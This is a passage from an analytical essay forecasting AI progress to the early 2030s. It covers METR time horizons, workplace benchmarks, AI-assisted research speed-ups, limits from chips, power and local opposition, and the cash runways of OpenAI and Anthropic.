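For a 2,000-hour horizon, the failure rate would have to fall to about 0.035% an hour. Agents can achieve this partly by getting better at noticing and correcting their mistakes, so they don't necessarily have to make 74 times fewer of them.

The 80% horizons METR has measured are shorter than this model predicts. On the original tasks, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*), but the model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. On the enlarged task set of early 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes and its 80% horizon at 1 hour 3 minutes, but the model predicts 4 hours 40 minutes for the latter. METR soon corrected an error in its calculations,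 which is why Cotra's 50% figure is lower. These results may not hold for the new tasks, but if the ratio between the two horizons were the same as for Opus 4.6, a 50% horizon of 27 hours would mean an 80% horizon of about two hours.

The gap is wide because an agent's failures are concentrated in certain tasks. When METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So agents consistently fail at some short tasks and complete some long ones. If employers can find out which tasks an agent reliably completes, they can safely hand over more than the 80% horizon suggests. Otherwise they have to check everything, which is the problem Narayanan raised about unpredictable agents.

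METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would need many very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result. It expects stricter horizons to grow at about the same rate as the 50% horizon. If so, requiring higher reliability would delay automation but not prevent it. With the wide gap measured for Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon would trail the 50% horizon by 3.8 doublings, or about 14 months at the current pace. Models would then reach an 80% success rate on year-long tasks around the end of 2029.

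How much labour an unreliable agent saves depends on how long it takes to check its work. Suppose a person needs 27 hours to do a task and three hours to check the AI's version, and must redo the whole task if the AI has failed. At a 50% success rate, the person spends an average of 3 + 13.5 = 16.5 hours, which saves about 40% of the time. At 80%, the average is 8.4 hours. But if checking takes 15 hours, as it might for a legal strategy, the average at 50% success is 28.5 hours, which is longer than doing the task without the AI. In all these cases, the employer still needs someone who can do the task.

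### Freelance projects and office tasks

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on 240 freelance projects from 23 fields. The AI receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work without help. Human evaluators then compare the result with what the paid freelancer delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours, according to the 2025 paper that introduced the index.

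The leading score has doubled about every three months since October 2025. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports results that Anthropic published in November: 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score in July had been 16.1%. Because the maximum is 100%, the leading score can double only once more. A client who gave all the projects to Fable 5.2 would still need a person for about three in five of them.

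GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in September 2025, tests single tasks instead of whole projects. The tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American output, and include legal briefs, patient care plans and engineering designs. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based them on their own work. Other professionals compare the AI's version with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 did so in about 71%, when AI systems were completing only a few per cent of projects on the Remote Labor Index.

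The two scores differ so much partly because projects are larger than tasks. If a project consisted of five tasks and a model did each of them acceptably 71% of the time, it would complete the whole project only 18% of the time. To reach 41%, it would have to succeed at each task about 84% of the time. This simplified example shows how steady progress on tasks can look like a sudden jump on projects. Many freelance projects also require video, three-dimensional models or architectural drawings, and AI models have been much worse at these than at documents and spreadsheets. The scoring differs too, since a document can be better than the human expert's and still contain a mistake that would make a client reject it.

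Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of the economy. They built their own test around chip design, biology, trading and other fields where they expect the most advanced AI to matter most, and they note that Fable 5.2 isn't worth its price for many ordinary tasks. Their selection may predict AI companies' revenue better, but GDPval's is more relevant to replacing most labour, because most wages are paid for ordinary work.

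Neither test covers everything an employee does. Freelance projects favour AI in one respect, because clients buy them from strangers and so have to explain what they want. Companies tend to keep work in-house when it is hard to explain. Ethan Mollick considers Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but points out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that his definition covers only intellectual tasks on a computer, and that most jobs also involve many other tasks.

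### Agents in real workplaces

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and research planning, and graded them as it would grade an employee. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average, but their work on every task would have been sent back for revision if a person had handed it in. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A more experienced researcher would probably have noticed that the experiment was faulty.

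Epoch also had to remove one task from the test because AI had become good enough at it. Claude Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Hong and colleagues expect more tasks to cross the line in this way, with little effect on employment or revenue until they do. Epoch's November test, which no model passed, repeated the exercise with newer models, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

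AI companies are a favourable setting for agents, because their staff know the models well and much of their work is programming. OpenAI published data on its own researchers' use of agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). The agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run models. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully required at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

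Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that METR's trend greatly overstates what AI can do at work. His figures imply that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, whereas an extrapolation from METR's older data gave 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September. He also says OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted.

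The comparison is somewhat unfair to METR, which never measured the 26.7 hours. Other people estimated that figure from a general index of AI ability. Researchers may also ask agents to do things that turn out to be impossible, one of the objections Naam has had to answer. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, an agent would need to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Still, the 46% result at OpenAI does not depend on extrapolation. It suggests a 50% horizon of less than three hours in real research work, about a tenth of the 27 hours METR found on its own tasks.

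### How much AI speeds up experienced developers

METR has also studied people working with AI. In its first trial, in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because it was measured with the models of that time. But the developers' mistake about their own speed is a good reason to be careful with managers' and workers' impressions of how much AI helps.

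A second trial began later that year, and METR published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers had kept tasks they did not want to do without AI out of the trial. By then AI had become useful enough that a fair comparison group was hard to find.

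METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) has since compared one model with another. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model, using either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its Fable 5, released about four months later. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The task suited AI because the program's running time gives an immediate score. A speed-up of this kind could let a company employ fewer developers, but the participants still chose what to try, so the result is not evidence that a model could do the work alone.

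### Learning on the job

Patel thinks the gap between tasks and jobs exists because models don't learn from experience as employees do. In a June 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he argued that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements as they practise. An LLM may learn a user's preferences during a session, but it forgets them when the session ends.

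Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends them away and writes detailed instructions for the next, who has never held a saxophone. Nobody will learn to play this way, however good the instructions become. Patel had tried using models to edit transcripts and do similar work for his podcast, and found that they did a mediocre job and, unlike a human assistant, could not improve through feedback.

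One reply is that a model can keep a great deal in its context, the text it has in front of it while it works. Amodei told Patel that a person might take days or weeks to read a million tokens, and that developers can make contexts longer. A million tokens is about 750,000 words. If an employee hears, reads and writes 36,000 words a day, equivalent to four hours of ordinary speech, a million tokens would cover about a month of their work. A year would take 12 million. But a model can have all this text available without having learned from it. Someone who reads transcripts of every meeting in the past year might still not know which colleague's objections the boss takes seriously.

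Agents can also write notes and read them at the start of the next session. This works well in programming, because most of what an agent needs to know is already in the code. Thousands of copies can read notes that one of them made, an advantage that people lack. Patel's saxophone example is an argument against relying on notes, which record only what the agent noticed and could put into words. That matters less for a bookkeeper, whose knowledge of a company is largely written down, than for a good sales manager, who may not be able to explain how they know that a customer is about to leave.

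A recent test of simulated office work suggests that the best models can now handle some of this. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) describes nine-hour workdays in which agents had to follow an organisation's rules while their responsibilities changed. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models stayed below 20%. If each day were independent, Fable 5.2 would complete all five days of a working week about 16% of the time. The test covers only one day at a time, so it doesn't measure whether an agent would be better at the job after six months, which is the ability Patel thinks is missing.

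### Work that is hard to score

Continual learning would not solve every problem. Some work is ill-defined, so deciding what counts as a good result is part of the job. METR found in its original study that agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of using an automatic score. For example, a program can pass all its tests and still be too badly organised for anyone to use.

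In its latest tests, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said he was not surprised that the models fell short on open-ended tasks.

Some evidence supports Todd's reply that models are improving at messy work about as fast as at tidy work. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found roughly exponential growth in time horizons in several other fields, from very different starting points. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, while those for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to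 100 times shorter.

If this reply is right, even a large gap means only a delay. Work with horizons 50 times shorter than those for software is 5.6 doublings behind, which is about 20 months at the current pace, or 40 months if horizons again double every seven months. But most of the fields METR compared have answers that a computer can check, which also makes them easy to train for. The models have not yet succeeded once at designing useful tests, so there is no trend to extrapolate for that work. Progress there may depend on whether skills learned from checkable tasks carry over, and an AI company can plan its borrowing around that far less confidently than around METR's software trend.

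## What could slow or speed progress before the early 2030s

How soon AI can do whole jobs depends partly on how fast models improve. Computing power is getting harder to add, because data centres, power stations and chip factories take years to build. But AI is doing more of the research that improves AI, so developers may get more out of each chip.

### Larger projects take longer

Epoch AI has modelled how construction times slow the growth of computing power. Nobody knows what a much larger system will earn, so investors are likely to expand in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and check the returns from each step before paying for the next. Larger projects take longer to go from planning to use, so investors also wait longer for those returns.

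| What the expansion requires | Spending on computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or a power station | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | About 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

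Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. In mid-2025, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing capacity, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Epoch estimates that longer lead times would move the date to around 2035. The delay is five years because the waits accumulate from one stage to the next. Adding just one year for each of the 1.8 tenfold steps between $15 billion and $1 trillion would delay the cluster by only about two years.

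The five-year figure is very uncertain. In the same article, Epoch estimates the added time at eight months per tenfold step, but accepts that it could be four months. Some companies also build much faster than usual. Elon Musk's xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

Developers have also been less cautious than the model assumes. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic has committed about $895 billion without waiting to see what each stage earns. Contracts like these can bring construction forward, but a chip factory would still take more than a year to open.

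### How fast the world can make chips

TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures all the leading AI chips. It prints their circuits with lithography machines, and only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced kind. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that from 2029 ASML may be able to supply only enough machines to raise world chip production by 20% a year. The estimate comes from Dylan Patel, who runs a semiconductor research firm. It agrees with a forecast by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. If each chip also improves by 30% a year, computing power grows by

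1.20 × 1.30 = 1.56

or 56% a year. The total available for AI has recently been tripling. A tenfold increase takes 2.1 years at the recent rate and 5.2 years at 56%.

ASML intends to increase its capacity to build its most advanced machines by nearly a third each year, according to Euronext's *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears*. But chip production depends on all the machines in use, and that total would grow more slowly. If chipmakers had 100 machines and ASML delivered 15 this year, then a third more each year after that, the number in use would grow by 15%, 17% and 20% in the first three years, respectively. Memory chip makers also compete for the same machines.

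Better chipmaking machines will help raise production. Wccftech's *ASML Sees Memory Chip Orders Explode Past Logic for the First Time* reports that ASML's chief executive expects one type of its machines to process at least 330 wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) an hour by about 2030. Even if all these efforts raised chip production by a third each year, computing power would grow by only 73% a year, and a tenfold increase would take just over four years.

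More money could loosen the limit, but only slowly. TSMC has spent $150 billion on factories and equipment in the past five years, and an AI industry earning trillions could pay for far more. However, a new factory ordered in 2029 would probably not open until 2033 or 2034. Chipmakers are also cautious about expanding because earlier booms ended badly. Bits&Chips' *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing* quotes Musk's complaint that they are comfortable expanding only at a rate "much less than we would like". Two of the largest memory makers expect the memory shortage to last until 2028 or even 2030.

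A war over Taiwan would be much worse than any of these delays, because it would probably destroy most of TSMC's factories. In February 2025 forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of an invasion before 2030 at 25%.

A chip shortage may make developers' cash last longer by limiting how many chips they can buy, but it also makes them pay more for the chips they get. The price of an hour of chip time rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

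### Electricity and local opposition

Even if chip sales stayed at their current level, AI would use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, according to 80,000 Hours. Other forecasts for that year range from 3.5% to 8.4%. Another tenfold expansion by 2030 would take the share to 40% or more. Amodei's projection implies that the whole industry would need 300 gigawatts in 2029, which is about a quarter of current American generating capacity, though some of that demand would be in other countries. The research organisation RAND projects that the United States will add only about 160 gigawatts of capacity between 2024 and 2028.

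The time it takes to build power stations is a bigger problem than the price of electricity. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so AI companies could afford to pay two or three times as much for it.

Companies also need permission to build data centres. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents complain about utility bills, water use and air pollution, Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). If opposition delayed every project by six months while capacity was tripling each year, the industry would have 42% less computing power at any date. The real effect should be much smaller, because a company that loses a vote in one town can usually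 build in another. The effect would grow if whole states adopted similar restrictions.

### Taking a larger share of the chips

The leading developers can increase their computing power faster than the world's total grows because other companies still use most AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the chips in operation worldwide at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million H100s. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million and Anthropic probably more than one million, together 15–20% of the total. These two companies, xAI, and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The remaining chips were used for work such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see and running models from smaller developers.

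OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch illustrates what happens if that continues. If two companies start with 20% of the world's AI computing and quadruple theirs each year while the total triples, their share after n years is

20% × (4/3)^n

They would have about 40% after two and a half years and 84% after five. Google, Meta and others also want more chips, so the room to expand would run out sooner. Anthropic has already rented all of xAI's first Colossus data centre.

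Once the leading developers use most of the chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as the total supply. Epoch calculates that the industry would then have to more than double its capital expenditure every year to keep quadrupling their computing power, even allowing for better chips. Doubling every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $16 trillion in 2031, about a seventh of today's world output. The world could spend that much on data centres only if AI were already making the economy grow much faster.

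Without that growth, progress would slow but not stop. Even if spending stayed flat, companies would add new chips every year, and each generation would be better than the last.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, is more optimistic about individual training runs. The largest run used only about 2.5% of the installed computing power, so individual runs too have room to grow faster than the total. If the largest run grew four- to fivefold a year and total capacity grew 2.3-fold, it would need all the world's AI chips in roughly five to seven years. Developers would have to slow down well before then, since they also need chips for experiments and paying customers. The report nevertheless concludes that current trends could continue to 2030 if investors keep paying, and forecasts that the largest models in 2030 will use 1,000 times the training compute of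 the largest in 2025.

### How much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's study of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for 11 weeks from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

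METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, which would make the later rise look too steep.

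Claude Mythos Preview alone can't account for all of the speed-up. That release put Anthropic about four months ahead of the old trend, while a year at 1.9 times the old pace would put it about 11 months ahead.

It is harder to tell how much of the speed-up comes from AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI assistance. By that estimate, AI now adds progress equal to about 0.7 times the old rate. But outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that it had been made to omit evidence, and it acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

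METR found nothing that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concludes that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI improves itself without needing people, less than a year away. This conclusion goes well beyond METR's measurement, which covers only tasks with clear answers. Research can double in speed without continuing to accelerate. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each improvement in AI has to speed up the next round of research by more than the growing difficulty of that research slows it down.

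Faster coding alone probably can't make AI research many times faster. In surveys, Anthropic's employees reported that AI's boost to their coding rose from 1.25 times to four times in seven months. The AI Futures Project estimates that the current gain at AI companies is about two times, and projects 20 times in 2028 if the trend continues. But research also involves deciding what to test and waiting for results. A commenter on an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher, assumed that this other work takes half of research time. On that assumption, a 20-fold gain in coding would make research only 1.9 times as fast. For research to speed up much more, AI would have to take over choosing the experiments.

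### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models do that on eight open-ended research problems, on subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models, with a budget of 40 hours on one H100 chip. The model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent ran the experiments every time, so that programming skill didn't affect the comparison. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the study compared the models with the best of them. If the expert took 40 hours of chip time to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient.

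Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the human experts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The leading models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since then.

The models' final results improved much more slowly. Their performance, measured by how good a solution they reached with the whole budget, has doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. The models were worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real or due to chance. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the two models they tested lost about half their efficiency, although four problems were too few to rule out chance.

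Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model solutions, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' solutions did either, so problems of this size may not require new ideas. But the larger advances in AI, such as reasoning models, did not come from choosing better settings for known methods.

Models seem weaker at another part of research, deciding which problems to work on. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to write research proposals using only papers available in 2025, then compared over 90,000 proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched people's broad directions but fell far behind on specific approaches. This test penalises good ideas that nobody published, so it partly measures conformity. Anthropic instead asked models to choose between two safety research proposals at a time. The best model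 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing.

### Whether a shortage of chips limits AI researchers

Many people doubt that AI can speed up its own development very much, because researchers have to test ideas and each test uses chips. If a company had a million AI researchers and no more chips than before, most of them would spend their time waiting for chips. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* quotes the *AI 2027* forecasters, who expected that without better choice of experiments, "we'd hit sharply diminishing returns due to hardware and latency bottlenecks".

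The usual reply is that a company can learn more from the chips it already has by choosing its experiments better. A company with enough chips for 100 experiments a month that chooses them 2.3 times as efficiently could learn as much as it previously would have from 230. If efficiency kept doubling every three months, it would grow 16-fold a year, much faster than the supply of chips.

This reply is strongest for small experiments. Some methods that work on a small model fail on a large one, so developers eventually have to test a method at full scale. Such a test may occupy thousands of chips for weeks, even if an AI chose it well. *TasteVal* does not show whether models save as much computing power at that scale.

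Progress also depends on how much of the research people still do. Jaffe and Sherburn combined their results with an economic model by Tom Cunningham and colleagues. In that model, progress sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index adds about 17% to research effort, but reported gains from AI tools come to only about 9%. When Jaffe and Sherburn added better choice of experiments, a fully automated laboratory passed the threshold under most of Cunningham's assumptions. A laboratory that still spent a third of its research budget on human researchers passed only under the more favourable half of them. If it also spent more than about 30% of the budget on experiments, it failed under all of them. AI could therefore be very good at choosing experiments and still not set off a self-sustaining acceleration.

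### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project has built the most detailed public model of how these forces interact. The project expects growth in computing power to slow gradually, and AI to take over the coding in AI research between about 2027 and 2030. AI would then surpass human experts at almost all cognitive work one to three years later. The length of that gap depends heavily on how fast AI gets better at choosing experiments as it becomes more capable.

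The model's median date for artificial superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is mid-2030 with the settings that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, chose in August 2026. In 51% of simulations, better choice of experiments is enough to make each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last. When Jaffe and Sherburn replaced Kokotajlo's assumed rate of improvement in research judgement with the faster rate they had measured, that share rose to 88% and the median date moved to late 2028.

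They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast. It assumes that the recent pace will continue, that their results on one chip also hold for the largest experiments, and that AI will get better at choosing problems as quickly as it has at choosing experiments. *IdeaTaste* and Anthropic's test cast doubt on the last assumption. The calculation is more useful for showing how sensitive the date is to its inputs, since changing one estimate moved it by more than a year and a half.

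Suppose a chip shortage cut growth in training compute from fourfold to 1.56-fold a year. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, better algorithms alone would multiply effective compute by nine each year, instead of by three as they do now.

| Growth in training compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Growth in effective compute | Time for a 12-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold, as now | Threefold, as now | 12-fold | 12 months |
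| 56% | Threefold | 4.7-fold | 19 months |
| 56% | 1.7-fold (half the pace) | 2.7-fold | 30 months |
| 56% | Ninefold (twice the pace) | 14-fold | 11 months |

Algorithmic progress could well slow down if AI doesn't help with the research, because fewer new chips would mean fewer experiments and the supply of human researchers is also limited. 80,000 Hours estimates that progress that used to take two years might then take five to seven. If AI permanently doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, it would make up for the whole slowdown in chips. The industry could then keep improving its models without the trillions of dollars that faster scaling would require.

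### Deliberate delay

Companies can also choose to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). The company is continuing smaller-scale research but, as an experiment, will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into AI capabilities.

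The training delay will probably make very little difference. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) models it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime, and other companies don't have to delay their own training. Amodei has also paused the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. That could matter more for funding, since a model earns little until customers can use it.

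A government could impose a longer delay on every developer in its country at once. 80,000 Hours thinks a severe regulatory crackdown could push back the larger training runs by several years. In the US Congress, the SAFE AI Act is the proposal that would affect the pace most directly. It is a discussion draft that would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it immediately, those measures would have little effect on training before mid-2028.

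## How long OpenAI's and Anthropic's money lasts

OpenAI and Anthropic have to keep paying for computing power however long chip factories, power stations or legislators delay progress. In December 2026 OpenAI was burning more than $4 billion a month, and its revenue had stopped growing. Anthropic was taking in more cash than it spent, but it had promised its suppliers about $900 billion.

### How fixed bills shorten a runway

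A company's runway in months is

runway = (cash + undrawn credit) / (monthly spending − monthly revenue)

Undrawn credit is money that lenders have agreed to provide if the company asks for it. The company in the earlier example had $30 billion and burned $2 billion a month, so its money would last fifteen months. Suppose it had planned to earn $6 billion a month and spend $8 billion, including $6 billion on computing, but it earns a third less, or $4 billion. If it pays only for the computing it uses, and customers use a third less, its computing bill also falls to $4 billion and it still burns $2 billion a month. Under a take-or-pay contract, it owes the full $6 billion however much computing it uses, so it burns $4 billion a month and its money lasts only seven and a half months.

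The same kind of contract raises profits while sales are growing. Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on computing in the first half of 2025, but only 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company attributes the change to revenue growing faster than the cost of capacity it had ordered in advance.

Accounting losses are a poor guide to runway because they can include costs that use no cash, such as paying staff in shares. OpenAI lost about $38.5 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* by Zitron (2026), who saw the audited accounts. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026) gives a smaller loss of about $21 billion, which is spending minus revenue. OpenAI burned only about $8 billion in cash that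 year. Anthropic's net loss is even more misleading as a guide to runway, because $94 billion of the $104 billion it reported for the first nine months of 2026 was an adjustment for financing agreements, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026).

### OpenAI's changing forecasts

OpenAI has repeatedly raised its cash burn forecasts. The first three rows below come from The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, and the last from The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Figures are in billions of dollars, and a plus sign means OpenAI expected to take in more cash than it spent.

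| Date of forecast | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 8 | 20 | 11 | +12 | +41 |
| Autumn 2025 | 17 | 35 | 47 | 8 | +38 |
| Early 2026 | 25 | 57 | 85 | 51 | +39 |
| December 2026 | 45 | 40 | | | |

The forecast for OpenAI's 2026 cash burn rose more than fivefold in under two years, to about $45 billion. OpenAI burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, which leaves about $41 billion for the other nine months, or $4.6 billion a month. 杨 attributes the increase mainly to computing contracts and to hardware projects, including OpenAI's own AI chip and a consumer device.

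OpenAI now expects to burn $85 billion in 2026 and 2027 together, only slightly more than the $82 billion it forecast in early 2026. But the new forecast assumes revenue of $105 billion in 2027, compared with about $62 billion in the earlier one. If OpenAI earned only $62 billion that year and spent what it now plans to, it would burn $83 billion in 2027 alone.

OpenAI's expected spending on computing up to 2030 has also varied. It told investors about $600 billion in February and $856 billion in July, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. The Decoder gives $665 billion for training and running models. 杨 reports an estimate from earlier in the year that OpenAI's computing contracts would cost about $750 billion by 2030. The other three figures are budgets, and a company can cut a budget more easily than it can leave a contract.

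### OpenAI's runway

At the end of November OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI replied that its annualised revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter. These figures need some caution because OpenAI partly projects them from recent use (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). For example, OpenAI's figure of $3 billion for annualised advertising revenue was based on sales on Cyber Monday, one of the year's busiest days for online shopping in America, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026).

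OpenAI is having trouble raising money too. It has cut the target for its latest funding round to $20 billion and given investors more time. It also has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026).

It still has a lot of cash. 杨 gives more than $100 billion at the end of September, and one anonymous source told Forlini that it had $130 billion in early December. A rough calculation puts the figure in between, at about $112 billion. The cash and new investment that Zitron described in *Running Dry* come to about $149 billion, from which I subtracted about $37 billion for cash burned from April to November.

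At $4.6 billion a month, $130 billion would last 28 months and $100 billion would last 22. But OpenAI plans to spend far more in 2027. Revenue of $105 billion and a burn of $40 billion imply spending of about $145 billion, compared with about $80 billion in 2026. The table shows how long the money would last from the start of 2027 if every later year were the same as 2027.

| Revenue in 2027 | Spending | Cash burn | Runway with $130 billion | Runway with $100 billion |
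|---|---|---|---|---|
| As planned, $105 billion | $145 billion | $40 billion | 39 months | 30 months |
| Double that of 2026, $70 billion | $145 billion | $75 billion | 21 months | 16 months |
| Flat at November's rate, $50 billion | $145 billion | $95 billion | 16 months | 13 months |
| Flat, with spending held at the 2026 level | $80 billion | $30 billion | 52 months | 40 months |

OpenAI will find it hard to reach its planned revenue of $105 billion in 2027. Its annualised revenue would have to grow about 3.8-fold during the year, from $50 billion to roughly $190 billion. If revenue stayed flat and OpenAI still spent as planned, it would run out of money in the first half of 2028.

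OpenAI would presumably cut its spending long before that. The last row shows that it could survive for years at its present size. How much it could cut depends on its contracts, most of which are private. Suppose OpenAI could save 40 cents for every dollar of expected revenue it didn't earn, because it needed less computing to serve customers. With flat revenue, it would then burn $73 billion in 2027 instead of $95 billion, and $130 billion would last 21 months instead of 16.

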